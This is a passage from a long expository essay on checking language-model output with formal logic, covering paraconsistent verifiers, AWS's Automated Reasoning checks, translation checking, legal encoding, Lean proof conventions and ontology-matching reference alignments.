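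In classical logic, a contradiction entails everything, so a single glut would let a verifier prove any statement. Allen and colleagues avoid this by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about one drug doesn't let the program prove arbitrary claims about another. They also prove that the logic's proof rules remain correct when a language model supplies the truth values. The program stores the model's first answer about each statement and reuses it, so the logic can treat the answers as a fixed assignment of truth values. The proof doesn't make those answers more accurate.

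The accuracy test covered six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks. The measure was macro-F1, which weights true and false statements equally and has a maximum of 1. Asking both questions raised the average score by 0.062 compared with asking for a single verdict. But it roughly doubled the cost, and the models gave a definite answer for only about 54% of the pairs, because the method gives no verdict on any glut or gap.

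The two scores are hard to compare because the single-verdict judge had to answer everything, while the two-sided judge could skip statements on which its judgments conflicted, and these were probably harder than average. A fairer test would let the single-verdict judge skip the same number of statements, perhaps those on which its repeated answers varied most. Allen and colleagues defend abstention as the sensible policy where mistakes have serious consequences, which is surely right for a verifier.

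A glut or gap is harder to interpret, because whether a statement looks contested or merely unknown depends a good deal on which company's model the designer uses. On one of the benchmarks, GPT models produced gluts (both verified and refuted) for 59% of the statements and almost no gaps (neither verified nor refuted). Claude models produced gluts for about 20% and gaps for about 30%.

The method looks best in a test on medication safety. Allen and colleagues wrote 28 general rules and 200 facts about drugs, and deliberately made some of the rules wrong, such as "All benzodiazepines are non-addictive". The program derived 712 further statements, queried GPT-4o about each one, and found 92 contradictions between the rules and the model's answers. For 25 opioids, the rules implied that the drug was non-addictive and the model's answers refuted this. Eleven more concerned beta-blockers, which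 the rules classed as safe for people with asthma. The rest of the knowledge base remained usable.

This is an advantage over VeriCoT's judge, which is given a general premise and has to come up with the exceptions itself. Here the program derives what a rule implies about Valium and sends a query about that drug. But the planted errors were about some of the best-documented drugs in medicine, and the results count only the contradictions the program found, so they don't show how many false statements it missed. The 92 contradictions may also come from far fewer mistakes, since a single bad rule about opioids would explain 25 of them.

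The method would help much less with Charlie. Allen and colleagues note that a model returns a gap when it has no information about something, such as a drug called "compound7". Most legal and administrative reasoning is about private people, so a model could neither verify nor refute the statements that the rules imply about them. Allen and colleagues suggest adding the knowledge base's information about a person to the prompt, but they haven't tested this.

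### Whose common sense?

Everything so far assumes that a background premise is either acceptable or not. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) makes the same assumption when it uses a language model to supply commonsense statements until the solver can answer. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, object that common sense varies between people. Their example is whether to take a present to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention presents. Two guests can both reason well and still disagree because they start from different beliefs about parties.

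They propose to ask what share of people would reach the conclusion. For premises S and conclusion c, they define its probability as

AP(S, c) = E_R [ 1(S ∧ L(R) ⊢ c) ].

Here R is a person chosen at random from those who know enough to answer, and L(R) is everything that person believes. The expression 1(...) equals 1 if the premises and the person's beliefs together prove c, and 0 otherwise. The average E_R is therefore the share of these people who would conclude c, and c counts as true if more of them would accept it than reject it.

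Averaging over whole people avoids treating premises as independent when they aren't. Suppose a conclusion needs two background premises and 70% of people accept each. Multiplying, which is correct only if the premises are independent, gives 49%, so the conclusion would narrowly fail. But if the same people accept both premises, 70% of people reach the conclusion. Cotnareanu and colleagues criticize an earlier system for multiplying in this way.

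Their program can't observe people's beliefs directly, so a language model generates them one at a time, and a solver checks after each one whether the beliefs so far settle the question. The program favours beliefs that leave few possibilities open, which keeps the chains of beliefs short. It repeats this process to get many sets of beliefs and takes a majority vote. With Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, this method was 88% accurate on logic problems adapted from the FOLIO benchmark. The method that assumes a single common sense reached 80%, and a vote among 20 ordinary chains of reasoning reached 77%. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the three methods scored within a percentage point of one another.

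These results show that trying several sets of beliefs helps. They don't show that the program estimates the share of people correctly, because each question has one right answer and Cotnareanu and colleagues don't compare the votes with a survey. All the imagined people come from one language model, so an assumption the model always makes will appear unanimous.

A verifier's designer might also not want a majority of the sampled beliefs to decide whether a step is valid. If 60% of them support the step, reporting that figure is more honest than reporting that the step is valid, especially when the user's own beliefs are among the other 40%.

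Even the benchmark depends on a doubtful definition. To create problems with missing premises, annotators took the FOLIO texts and replaced some words with others that were supposed to mean the same. In the paper's example they change "professor" to "teacher" in parts of a problem, so that the solver needs the premise

∀x (professor(x) ↔ teacher(x)).

Most people would accept that professors are teachers. But the formula also implies that every teacher is a professor, which is false of primary school teachers, for example.

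## Who sets the definitions when rules or theorems are turned into logic?

A company that checks its chatbot against its own leave policy has an easier task than a verifier that relies on common sense, because it can decide the background truths in advance and use them for every answer. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has offered such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. The customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, the service turns it into logic, and a solver checks the chatbot's answers against that logic. The customer nominally controls the definitions, but language models make many of the choices, some of which are easy to miss.

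### From a staff handbook to a verdict

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service first extracts a "policy" from the document. The policy consists of rules in formal logic and a list of the variables they use. One example rule is

(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave,

which makes full-time employees eligible once they have worked there for more than 12 months.

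Suppose an employee writes that she is full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her that she can take parental leave. Several language models independently translate the exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). A solver then checks the claim against the premises and the policy, which serves as the background B. The main verdicts are:

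- Valid: the premises and the policy entail the claim.
- Invalid: they entail that the claim is false.
- Satisfiable: they leave the claim open.
- Impossible: the premises contradict the policy, or the policy contradicts itself.
- Translation ambiguous: too few of the models agreed on what the text means.

Two more findings cover text that doesn't fit the policy's variables and text that is too complex to process.

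The service compares the translations by meaning, so two models can write a formula differently and still agree. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The confidence score of a translation with premises P and claim C is the share of all the translations that entail "if P then C" without contradicting P. By default, three models translate the text and all three have to agree, though the customer can lower this threshold. If they don't agree, the service returns two competing translations and a situation that fits one but not the other.

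The leave rule gives a sufficient condition for leave but not a necessary one. The verdict is therefore only "satisfiable" whether the chatbot tells a part-time employee that she can take leave or that she can't, because no rule grants her leave or excludes her. Most people who read "Full-time employees are eligible after 12 months" in a handbook would conclude that part-time employees aren't. Zaenen and colleagues' term for this kind of inference is conversational implicature, and someone has to decide whether it belongs in the policy.

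### Definitions outside the rules

Each variable has a plain-English description, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. A good description of tenureMonths includes an instruction to convert years into months. Without that instruction, a model may translate "I've worked here for 2 years" as tenureMonths = 2.

Some descriptions define terms rather than just convert units. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends a description of isFullTime that tells the models to choose "true" for people who work 40 or more hours a week and "false" for people who work fewer. At an employer whose full-time contracts are for 37.5 hours, this would classify most of the staff as part-time. The 40-hour threshold isn't one of the rules, so the solver never receives it, and it won't appear in the list of rules that the service gives in support of a verdict. An employee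 who writes that she is full-time and works 38 hours also fits both halves of the description, so the models may well disagree about her.

The choice of data types can also add background assumptions. If a customer creates a variable whose only values are VETERAN and TEACHER, the policy implies that no teacher is a veteran and that every person it covers is one or the other. In Carnap's terms, the customer has added two meaning postulates, probably without noticing. AWS warns against this mistake.

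AWS also suggests having a language model rewrite long documents as explicit rules before uploading them, and add "sanity rules" for common-sense constraints, such as that an account balance can't be negative. This is false at a bank that allows overdrafts, where a customer who mentions that she is $50 overdrawn would get the verdict "impossible". AWS does tell its customers to review whatever the model writes.

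Missing variables cause the opposite problem. Suppose a school's policy lets students with a doctor's note hand in homework late, and a student says he has a *fake* doctor's note. AWS acknowledges that the service may label the conclusion that he can hand in his homework late as valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service will probably also list "fake doctor's note" as something it couldn't translate, but an application that reads only the verdict will miss that.

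### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which sentences become rules, and with which variables | The extracting model, unless the customer changes them |
| What the variables mean | The customer, or a model that drafts the descriptions |
| What the user and the chatbot meant | The translating models |
| How many models must agree | The customer, starting from AWS's default |
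| What happens after a verdict | The customer's application |

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service reports its findings but doesn't block anything. The last row follows from this limit. The employee whose leave is at stake has a say only if the application asks her what she meant. AWS recommends asking as one response to an ambiguous translation.

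AWS gives customers a report to help them review a policy, linking each rule to the supporting statements in the source document. The report can't resolve ambiguities in the document itself. An and colleagues reviewed a policy that the service had extracted from the airline Ryanair's refund rules. The rules offered a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it was unclear whether passengers who still took the flight could claim it. It was also unclear how the rules about a death before the day of travel applied to a death on the day itself.

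An and colleagues write that only subject matter experts can resolve such ambiguities. That seems slightly wrong, because an expert on refunds may know what other airlines do, but Ryanair has to decide what it offers.

The review also found a conflict between two parts of the document. An early sentence denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later one grants refunds to passengers the airline refused to board. The extracting model had turned both into rules without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been refused boarding that she could get a refund, the verdict was "impossible". A human reader would treat the later sentence as an exception to the earlier one, but in classical logic both rules apply at once.

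In June 2026 AWS automated more of this work with two procedures that a customer can start, announced in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). In the first, the customer writes tests, each with a sample exchange and its expected verdict, and the system works out what to change so that the policy passes.

Suppose the employer adds a test in which the chatbot tells a part-time employee that she can't take leave, and the expected verdict is "valid". The system could pass the test by adding a rule that no part-time employee is eligible. It could also pass by changing the original rule so that employees are eligible if *and only if* they are full-time and have worked there for more than 12 months. A full-time employee who joined six months ago is ineligible under the second change, but the first doesn't determine whether she is eligible.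 So although the employer wrote the test, the system also made a decision when it chose how to pass it.

The second procedure rewrites variable descriptions and type definitions so that the models disagree less often. This is useful when a description omits months. When the ambiguity comes from the customer's document, as with Ryanair's delayed passengers, a clearer description may impose one reading, and the airline then gets no warning that it has a decision to make. Carnap left such decisions to whoever designs the formal language, but here it is hard to say who that is.

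### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertised the service's launch with a post called AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which doesn't define the figure. The measure that matches it in An and colleagues' paper is one they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong "valid" verdicts ÷ all verdicts).

The service was tested on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, with each answer checked three times. Of the 1,689 verdicts, 1,131 were on answers that should pass and 558 were on answers that should not. The table shows the results for a single translation and for two agreement thresholds.

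| | One translation | Two of three agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed (of 1,131) | 317 | 191 | 169 |
| Bad answers passed (of 558) | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Share of passes that were right | 92.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% |

A verifier that passed nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that passed everything would still reach 67% on this test, because two thirds of the answers were good. At the strictest setting, the service passed only 14.9% of the good answers. Its accuracy, the share of all answers it correctly sorted into valid and not valid, was 42.4%.

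An and colleagues defend their measure by saying that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often one will be wrongly approved. An answer that doesn't pass can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff. This is a sensible priority for a bank, but a person who sees the word "valid" needs to know how often it is wrong. In this test, it was wrong about once in 18 times.

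Requiring all three models to agree removed 17 wrong passes and 148 right ones. Agreement can't catch a mistake that all three models make, and Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies share many of their errors. It also can't catch a mistake in the policy, since all three models translate into the same variables.

Nobody had reviewed the policies in this test. In the Ryanair study, several hours of human review raised the number of good answers passed from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced the bad ones passed from two to none out of 18. That is encouraging, although the reviewers had used some of the 62 test cases while revising the policy.

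### Checking the translation itself

A solver can't tell whether a formula means the same thing as the English sentence it was translated from. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, try to check this without asking another language model. Their program uses a large English grammar that linguists wrote by hand to work out the possible readings of a sentence. It then converts those readings into formulas and has a solver test whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

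"Every student read a book", for example, has two readings:

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

"Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book, possibly a different one, or that they all read the same one. FOL-Proof certifies a formula that matches either reading. It rejects a formula only after searching every reading it can handle and finding no match, and it abstains if the search is incomplete. It has a fourth outcome for formulas that break the rules of the notation.

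Clark and Katz tested the program on 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error, and it classified all of them correctly. The best of three small language models accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones, though leading models would probably do much better. They also used FOL-Proof to filter three sets of reasoning puzzles, letting a program answer a question only if every sentence in it had a certificate. All its answers were right, but it could answer only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in the three sets.

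A certificate means that the formula is *a* reading of the sentence, which may not be the one the writer intended. If a teacher meant that each student read some book or other, but the model produced a formula meaning that they all read the same book, FOL-Proof would still certify it, and a verifier could then accept that as true. In a few cases the program certified readings that speakers would hardly ever intend, such as taking "Some student is not tired" to mean that no student is tired.

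FOL-Proof also leaves the background truths for someone else to supply. It matches different forms of a word, such as "saw" and "see", but not synonyms, so it doesn't settle whether a professor is a teacher. Clark and Katz also had to set conventions for each set of puzzles. For example, "the cat" names a particular animal in one set, while "cat" is a class in another. They used a language model to help write down these choices before hard-coding them.

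### When a wrong translation gets the right verdict

A translation error can go unnoticed because it doesn't always change the verdict. Suppose a handbook requires more than 12 months of service and the model translating it into logic writes "at least 12". Both rules give the same verdict for an employee with six months of service or one with 18, and they differ only for someone with exactly 12.

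Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, compared 950 formal translations that language models had produced for 197 problems, each with a reference translation. In 260 cases the translation gave the same verdict as the reference but wasn't equivalent to it, so checking the verdict alone would miss the error.

Singh and colleagues trained a language model to tell good translations from bad ones. They measured the chance that it scores a randomly chosen good translation above a randomly chosen bad one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Their model reached 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five samples. Once trained, the model takes only the problem and the translation as input, but it learned what counts as correct from reference translations, so whoever wrote those set the standard.

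Reference translations can be wrong too. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in 42.5% of the references in one part of FOLIO, the benchmark that contains the professors and teachers example, and in 42% of the references in part of another dataset. Correcting them changed by up to 23 percentage points the estimates of how well language models translate.

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, had similar trouble with datasets for translating instructions into temporal logic, which can express that something happens before, after or until something else. They removed up to 48.43% of the entries because of ambiguity, test items that also appeared in the training data, formulas that were trivially true or false, and formulas that didn't suit their version of the logic. In the two datasets with ambiguities about time, they removed 60 entries, or about 31%, because of those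 ambiguities.

One of the ambiguous instructions was "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. On a strict reading, a robot breaks this instruction if it passes through AP2 on its way to AP1. The datasets consistently used the looser reading, which allows this. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict reading, because a cooperative writer wouldn't include "first" for no reason. A system trained on such data can learn the looser reading and score well, even though the English doesn't require that reading.

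Real rules are harder to translate into logic consistently. Saha and colleagues had four language models translate 98 short instructions, averaging nine words, and all four gave formulas with the same meaning 86.7% of the time. For 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words, the figure was 25.0%. Longer texts also give models more chances to make mistakes, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference. The result is still worrying for AWS's approach, which compares independent translations of the question and answer but takes the rules from a single extraction that the customer has to check.

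### Three people and one copyright act

People disagree too, not only language models. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The three had already worked together on a similar project. In the first week, they each coded four sections on exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting, without talking to one another. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then separately coded three other sections.

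| Average overlap between two coders | Terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, working alone | 4.27% | 0% |
| Week 2, after agreeing on key terms | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Week 1, after clean-up | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, after clean-up | 84.86% | 38.72% |

The researchers cleaned up the rules by standardizing spelling, tenses and capital letters, and by repairing rules that wouldn't run. These figures exaggerate the disagreement about the law, because the program that calculated them compared text strings. One coder used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight narrower ones, but the two may have understood the section the same way.

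But differences in style can also affect the result. One section gives copyright owners an exclusive right over the commercial rental of certain works "other than a computer program". The first coder wrote one rule, which grants the right if the work is *not* a computer program. The second wrote a general rule granting the right and an exception for computer programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues call both technically sound. The two versions give different results, though, when nobody has said whether a particular work is a computer program. In the logic the coders used, the first version doesn't grant the right, because its condition hasn't been established, while the second does, because its exception hasn't been established either.

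A later experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), gave two groups of four people a shared method for coding much the same sections, and reported a significant improvement. A shared method makes coders more consistent, but they could all still make the same mistake about the law. Witt and colleagues mention legal errors in the code of "robodebt", an Australian welfare system. The government wrongly demanded money from people hundreds of thousands of times, and the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

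Asking lawyers to check the code helps only to a degree. The designers of *Catala* (2021), a programming language for legislation, gave lawyers a two-hour course and then showed them code containing a deliberate mistake. Seven lawyers said that they could certify the code as doing exactly what the law says, and only two of the seven spotted the mistake. The designers found this very encouraging after so little training, which is fair, but a verifier's operators should not treat such a signature as proof. (The lawyers were French and the law was American, which can't have helped.)

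*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) argues that every coded version of a law is an interpretation, and that only the courts can give the authoritative one. Courts interpret only the provisions that someone has disputed before them, so most of a statute has no authoritative interpretation to compare the code with.

The state could also publish its own definitions. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of Italy's electoral law, describes a proposal by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that governments issue an official machine-readable version of their rules. Everyone who programs the electoral law now has to interpret it independently, and the study found that its ambiguities can lead to different outcomes from the same votes.

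### What a Lean proof leaves people to read

Mathematics is best suited to this kind of checking. An and colleagues note that the background is usually already formal, often because people wrote it by hand, so a language model only has to translate the new problem.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a fairly small program, certifies every step it accepts, and *Position* (2026) points out that this holds even when a language model proposes the steps. If the kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms and definitions it uses. People can rely on this without reading the proof, but they still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it to know whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

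Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, defines division so that 1/0 = 0, although mathematicians normally leave 1/0 undefined. A function in Lean has to return something for every input of the right type, and Mathlib's developers found a dummy value more convenient than having to prove, at every division, that the denominator isn't zero. This doesn't cause a contradiction, because the library's law that (a/b) × b = a requires b to be nonzero.

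The convention can still change what a translated statement means. "Some real number has a reciprocal of zero" is false in ordinary mathematics. Its obvious translation into Lean, ∃x (1/x = 0), is true, because x can be zero and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. In SMT-LIB, the language of AWS's rules, 1/0 has a value but the language doesn't fix which one, so a solver would find 1/0 = 0 satisfiable but not valid.

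The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how well this division of labour can work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that he found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, which also confirmed the proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

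Even 76,000 lines would be a lot to read, but the hypothesis itself is short. Mathlib's version is that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is ½.

The zeta function ζ has no value at 1 in textbooks, but Mathlib has to give it one, and its definition happens to produce about −0.98. Since that isn't zero, the convention doesn't affect the Riemann hypothesis, but a reader has to check conventions like this.

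A reader also has to check that Mathlib's ζ is the right function. Its definition doesn't look like the familiar sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., but Mathlib contains proofs that the two are equal wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that its ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so the definition must be right everywhere except at 1. An employer can't prove in this way that 40 hours is the right definition of "full-time".

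Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Checkers look at this list because an author could have assumed something convenient or left a gap that Lean filled with a placeholder. Most of Mathlib relies on three standard axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, from which Lean derives the law of excluded middle.

Constructivists, who accept an existence claim only if there is a way to find an example, dispute the law of excluded middle. They reject, for instance, a well-known proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power of √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of √2 gives 2, which is also an example. The proof assumes that one of these cases must hold but doesn't show which. A constructivist can agree that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and still not accept this proof, and the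 list of axioms shows her exactly where she disagrees.

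## What has ontology matching learned about deciding that two terms mean the same?

A verifier that checks answers against one handbook needs only that handbook's definitions. If it has to combine two organizations' rules, it also needs to match the terms that mean the same, which computer scientists call ontology matching. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run ontology-matching competitions since 2004. They provide a long record of people deciding whether terms match, and some evidence of how far other people accept those decisions.

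One of OAEI's tests, the Conference track, uses 16 ontologies that describe organizing academic conferences in different words. For example, one has "hasAuthor" where another has "writtenBy".

A matcher is a program that compares two ontologies and produces an alignment, which is a set of correspondences. Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, in *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings*, define a correspondence as a term from each ontology, a relation between the two terms and a confidence between 0 and 1, plus an identifier. The relation is usually equivalence, but it can also be that one term includes the other or that they exclude each other. A matcher might produce

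⟨Chairman, Chair, equivalent, 0.9⟩.

In logic, a match between "Chairman" and "Chair" becomes ∀x (Chairman(x) ↔ Chair(x)). This formula works like one of Carnap's meaning postulates, except that Carnap let whoever designs a language decide how its words are related. These two words come from vocabularies with different authors, and neither author is in charge of both.

OAEI's organizers score a matcher against a reference alignment, a set of correspondences that they treat as correct. Suppose the reference contains ten correspondences, and a matcher produces eight, six of which are in the reference. Its precision is the share of its correspondences that are in the reference, 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall is the share of the reference that it found, 6/10 = 0.6. The F-measure combines the two:

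F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67.

If one of the matcher's other two correspondences is correct but missing from the reference, it still counts as a mistake.

### Two logical tests

Some bad alignments can be spotted without a reference alignment because they have unwanted consequences. Suppose a medical society and a computing society both use the terms "speaker" and "participant". The computing society makes all its speakers register, so its ontology contains the axiom that every speaker is a participant. The medical society counts only people who have paid the registration fee as participants, and its invited speakers often don't pay. Its ontology has no axiom relating the two terms.

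A matcher finds the same two names in both ontologies and equates them:

∀x (MedSpeaker(x) ↔ CompSpeaker(x))

∀x (MedParticipant(x) ↔ CompParticipant(x))

With the computing society's axiom, ∀x (CompSpeaker(x) → CompParticipant(x)), these entail

∀x (MedSpeaker(x) → MedParticipant(x)).

The medical society never accepted this. A verifier that used the alignment as background would approve the step from "Dr Okafor is an invited speaker" to "Dr Okafor is a participant", and could then conclude that she has paid.

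An alignment is conservative if it adds no new inclusion between two terms of the same ontology, and this one fails that test. It is the same idea as checking whether the rules for a new word, such as Carnap's two rules for "qualified", entail any statement that doesn't contain the word.

The other test is coherence. An alignment is coherent if every term that could apply to something before the two ontologies were merged still can afterwards. The alignment above is coherent, but it wouldn't be if the medical society had also declared that no speaker is a participant. Every medical speaker would then have to both be and not be a participant, so no medical speakers could exist. A solver that checked only for contradictions would miss this until someone entered a speaker's name, because all the formulas are true of a conference with no speakers. The program therefore has to test each term separately.

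Both kinds of failure are common. In *Towards annotating potential incoherences in BioPortal mappings*, Faria, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues checked the correspondences between 19 pairs of biomedical ontologies in a public repository. They found logical errors in 11 pairs, and these errors involved on average 22% of the correspondences in each.

OAEI (2025) lists the new inclusions that matchers' alignments produced most often in the Conference track. One, which is almost the example above, made every invited speaker a conference participant in an ontology called "conference". It appeared five times, always when a matcher aligned that ontology with one called "ekaw". In another ontology, new inclusions made every record of attendance a city and every PowerPoint presentation a document.

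The inclusion about cities is obviously a matching error. The one about PowerPoint is true as most people understand "document", and the ontology's author may just not have written it down. OAEI warns that conservativity violations can be false alarms for this reason. Whether invited speakers are participants depends on the conference. The test flags all three in the same way, so it is mainly useful for finding cases for people to judge.

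### Which correspondence to drop

Researchers repair an alignment by removing correspondences until the unwanted consequence disappears. In the example of the two societies, removing either correspondence is enough, and there is no logical reason to prefer one repair to the other. Without the correspondence for speakers, though, nobody can search both societies' programmes for speakers at once, and without the one for participants, nobody can add up the societies' attendance figures.

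Smaller repairs are also possible, because an equivalence consists of two one-way statements and either can be dropped alone. The unwanted inclusion needs only one half of the participant equivalence, the statement that every participant by the computing society's standard is also one by the medical society's. Dropping that half seems the best solution here, since the computing society can still count the medical society's paying participants as participants. But a program couldn't identify it as the best from the formulas alone, because dropping "every medical speaker is a speaker by the computing society's standard" would also remove the inclusion.

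Solimando and colleagues faced a similar choice in a project on oil and gas industry data. One ontology came from a company database, and engineers preferred the other for writing queries. A matcher had placed the database's "exploration wellbore" under the engineers' "exploration well" with a confidence of 0.6, and had equated it with their "exploration borehole" with a confidence of 0.8. Together these mappings entail that every exploration borehole is an exploration well, so an engineer who asked for wells would also get data about wellbores.

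Their program dropped the correspondence with the lower confidence. That was probably right, since the database's axioms treat a wellbore as something that belongs to a well. But matchers compute confidence largely from the terms' names and positions in the two ontologies. They would give "Participant" and "participant" a high score no matter how differently the two societies used the word.

The program also needs an assumption to recognize violations. It treats two terms of one ontology as excluding each other unless one is under the other or some third term is under both. For the medical society, it would assume that no speaker is a participant, which is false, since some speakers do pay. The program uses this assumption only to find suspicious correspondences, but the assumption can also make it miss some. If the medical society had a term for speakers who have paid, that term would be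 under both "speaker" and "participant". The program would then not flag the new inclusion, even though the invited speakers still haven't paid.

Solimando and colleagues describe their approach as "better safe than sorry". It removed between 16% and 48% of the correspondences, depending on the ontologies. They also applied it to OAEI's own reference alignments and found many violations. One alignment in the Conference track had 11, and the program removed 6 of its 32 one-way statements to get rid of them.

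Other researchers prefer to keep the correspondences and add the new inclusion to the ontology, reasoning that its author probably forgot it. Solimando and colleagues reply that they couldn't change either of the oil ontologies, because the engineers' ontology recorded knowledge that the community had already agreed on and the other described an existing database. That is a good reason, but it concerns who has authority over the definitions. If the ontologies' authors were available, it would be sensible to ask them.

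### Where the right answers came from

In 2014, Cheatham and Hitzler's *Conference v2.0* examined the Conference track's reference alignments, which developers were using to report scores for nearly every new matcher. The track had started in 2006 without reference alignments. For the first two years, experts labelled matchers' correspondences as correct, incorrect or unclear, and the organizers held "consensus workshops" to discuss the unclear and interesting ones.

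In 2008, the organizers produced reference alignments for five of the ontologies by majority vote among three evaluators, and discussed them at that year's workshop. They gave every correspondence a confidence of 1.0, so users couldn't tell a two-to-one vote from a unanimous one. By 2009, the references covered seven ontologies and the workshops had stopped.

As more matchers entered each year, the organizers cut back the manual labelling to keep up. They dropped the label "unclear" and had experts check only the 100 correspondences with the highest matcher confidence. By 2011 they did no manual labelling. Cheatham and Hitzler find each step understandable but think each lost some nuance.

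In their workshop papers between 2006 and 2013, developers of ontology matchers didn't question a single correspondence in the reference alignments. This may not mean they agreed with them all, because a developer who wants a good score has more reason to match the reference than to dispute it.

### Thirteen experts

Cheatham and Hitzler first collected the 757 correspondences that appeared in the references or in the output of any 2013 matcher. They asked people who knew about both ontologies and academic conferences to judge them, but the experts "politely refused" to judge so many. Of the 309 correspondences in the references, the researchers then kept only the 168 that at least one of the 15 better matchers had missed. The other 141 were simple cases in which the two names were the same.

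Thirteen experts answered yes or no to questions of the form "Does labelA mean the same thing as labelB?" They could see the axioms about both terms, translated into English. A majority accepted 106 of the 168 correspondences and rejected the other 62, which make up about a fifth of the whole reference alignment.

The experts disagreed with one another as well. They were unanimous on only nine correspondences, all of which they accepted, and six of those paired terms with the same or nearly the same name. They split 7 to 6 on 40 of the 168 correspondences. If they had tossed coins, about 70 of the votes would have been that close, so they weren't guessing. The average margin was 43 percentage points, or roughly nine votes to four.

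Some of the disputed pairs look like synonyms. Researchers on an earlier project had found three correspondences suspicious, and the experts' votes supported that suspicion for one of them. Eleven of the thirteen experts accepted "WelcomeTalk" and "Welcome address", and nine accepted "SocialEvent" and "Social program", but only five accepted "Attendee" and "Delegate". A delegate often represents an organization and an attendee may not, although many conferences use the words interchangeably.

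When Cheatham and Hitzler scored the experts individually against the old reference, their F-measures ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, while the best matcher, YAM++, scored 0.74. This comparison favors the experts, because they only accepted or rejected correspondences already in the reference. Unlike the matchers, they could not add wrong ones, so their precision was perfect. With perfect precision, YAM++ would have scored about 0.82, higher than the lowest expert score.

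Another limit of the design is that the experts couldn't add correspondences the three evaluators had overlooked. Cheatham and Hitzler also assumed that the experts would have accepted all 141 easy ones, which is likely but not certain. That assumption would fail for the medical and computing societies, because their dispute is over two terms with the same name.

The yes-or-no question is a bigger problem. An expert who thought that every delegate is an attendee, but not the reverse, had to answer no, and so did one who thought the terms had nothing in common. An expert who was unsure had to pick a side. The question also left out the alignment's purpose. Cheatham and Hitzler point out that merging search results and reasoning across two datasets place different demands on an alignment. Some of the 7-to-6 votes may therefore come from experts who had different purposes in mind and would have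 agreed if given the same one.

### What the votes did to the scores

Cheatham and Hitzler published a new version of the reference in which each correspondence's confidence is the share of experts who accepted it. There are two ways to use it. The discrete method counts a correspondence as correct if at least half of the experts accepted it and discards the rest. The continuous method uses the shares themselves. If b is the confidence in the reference and s is the matcher's confidence, then over all correspondences

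- true positives = Σ b × s
- false positives = Σ (s − b), wherever s is larger
- false negatives = Σ (b − s), wherever b is larger.

If 85% of people accept a correspondence and a matcher gives it a confidence of 0.40, the correspondence counts as 0.34 of a true positive and 0.45 of a false negative. Missing a correspondence that nearly everyone accepts therefore counts more heavily against a matcher than missing a controversial one.

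The table shows how four of the 15 matchers fared.

| F-measure | Original reference | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAM++ | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| AMLback | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
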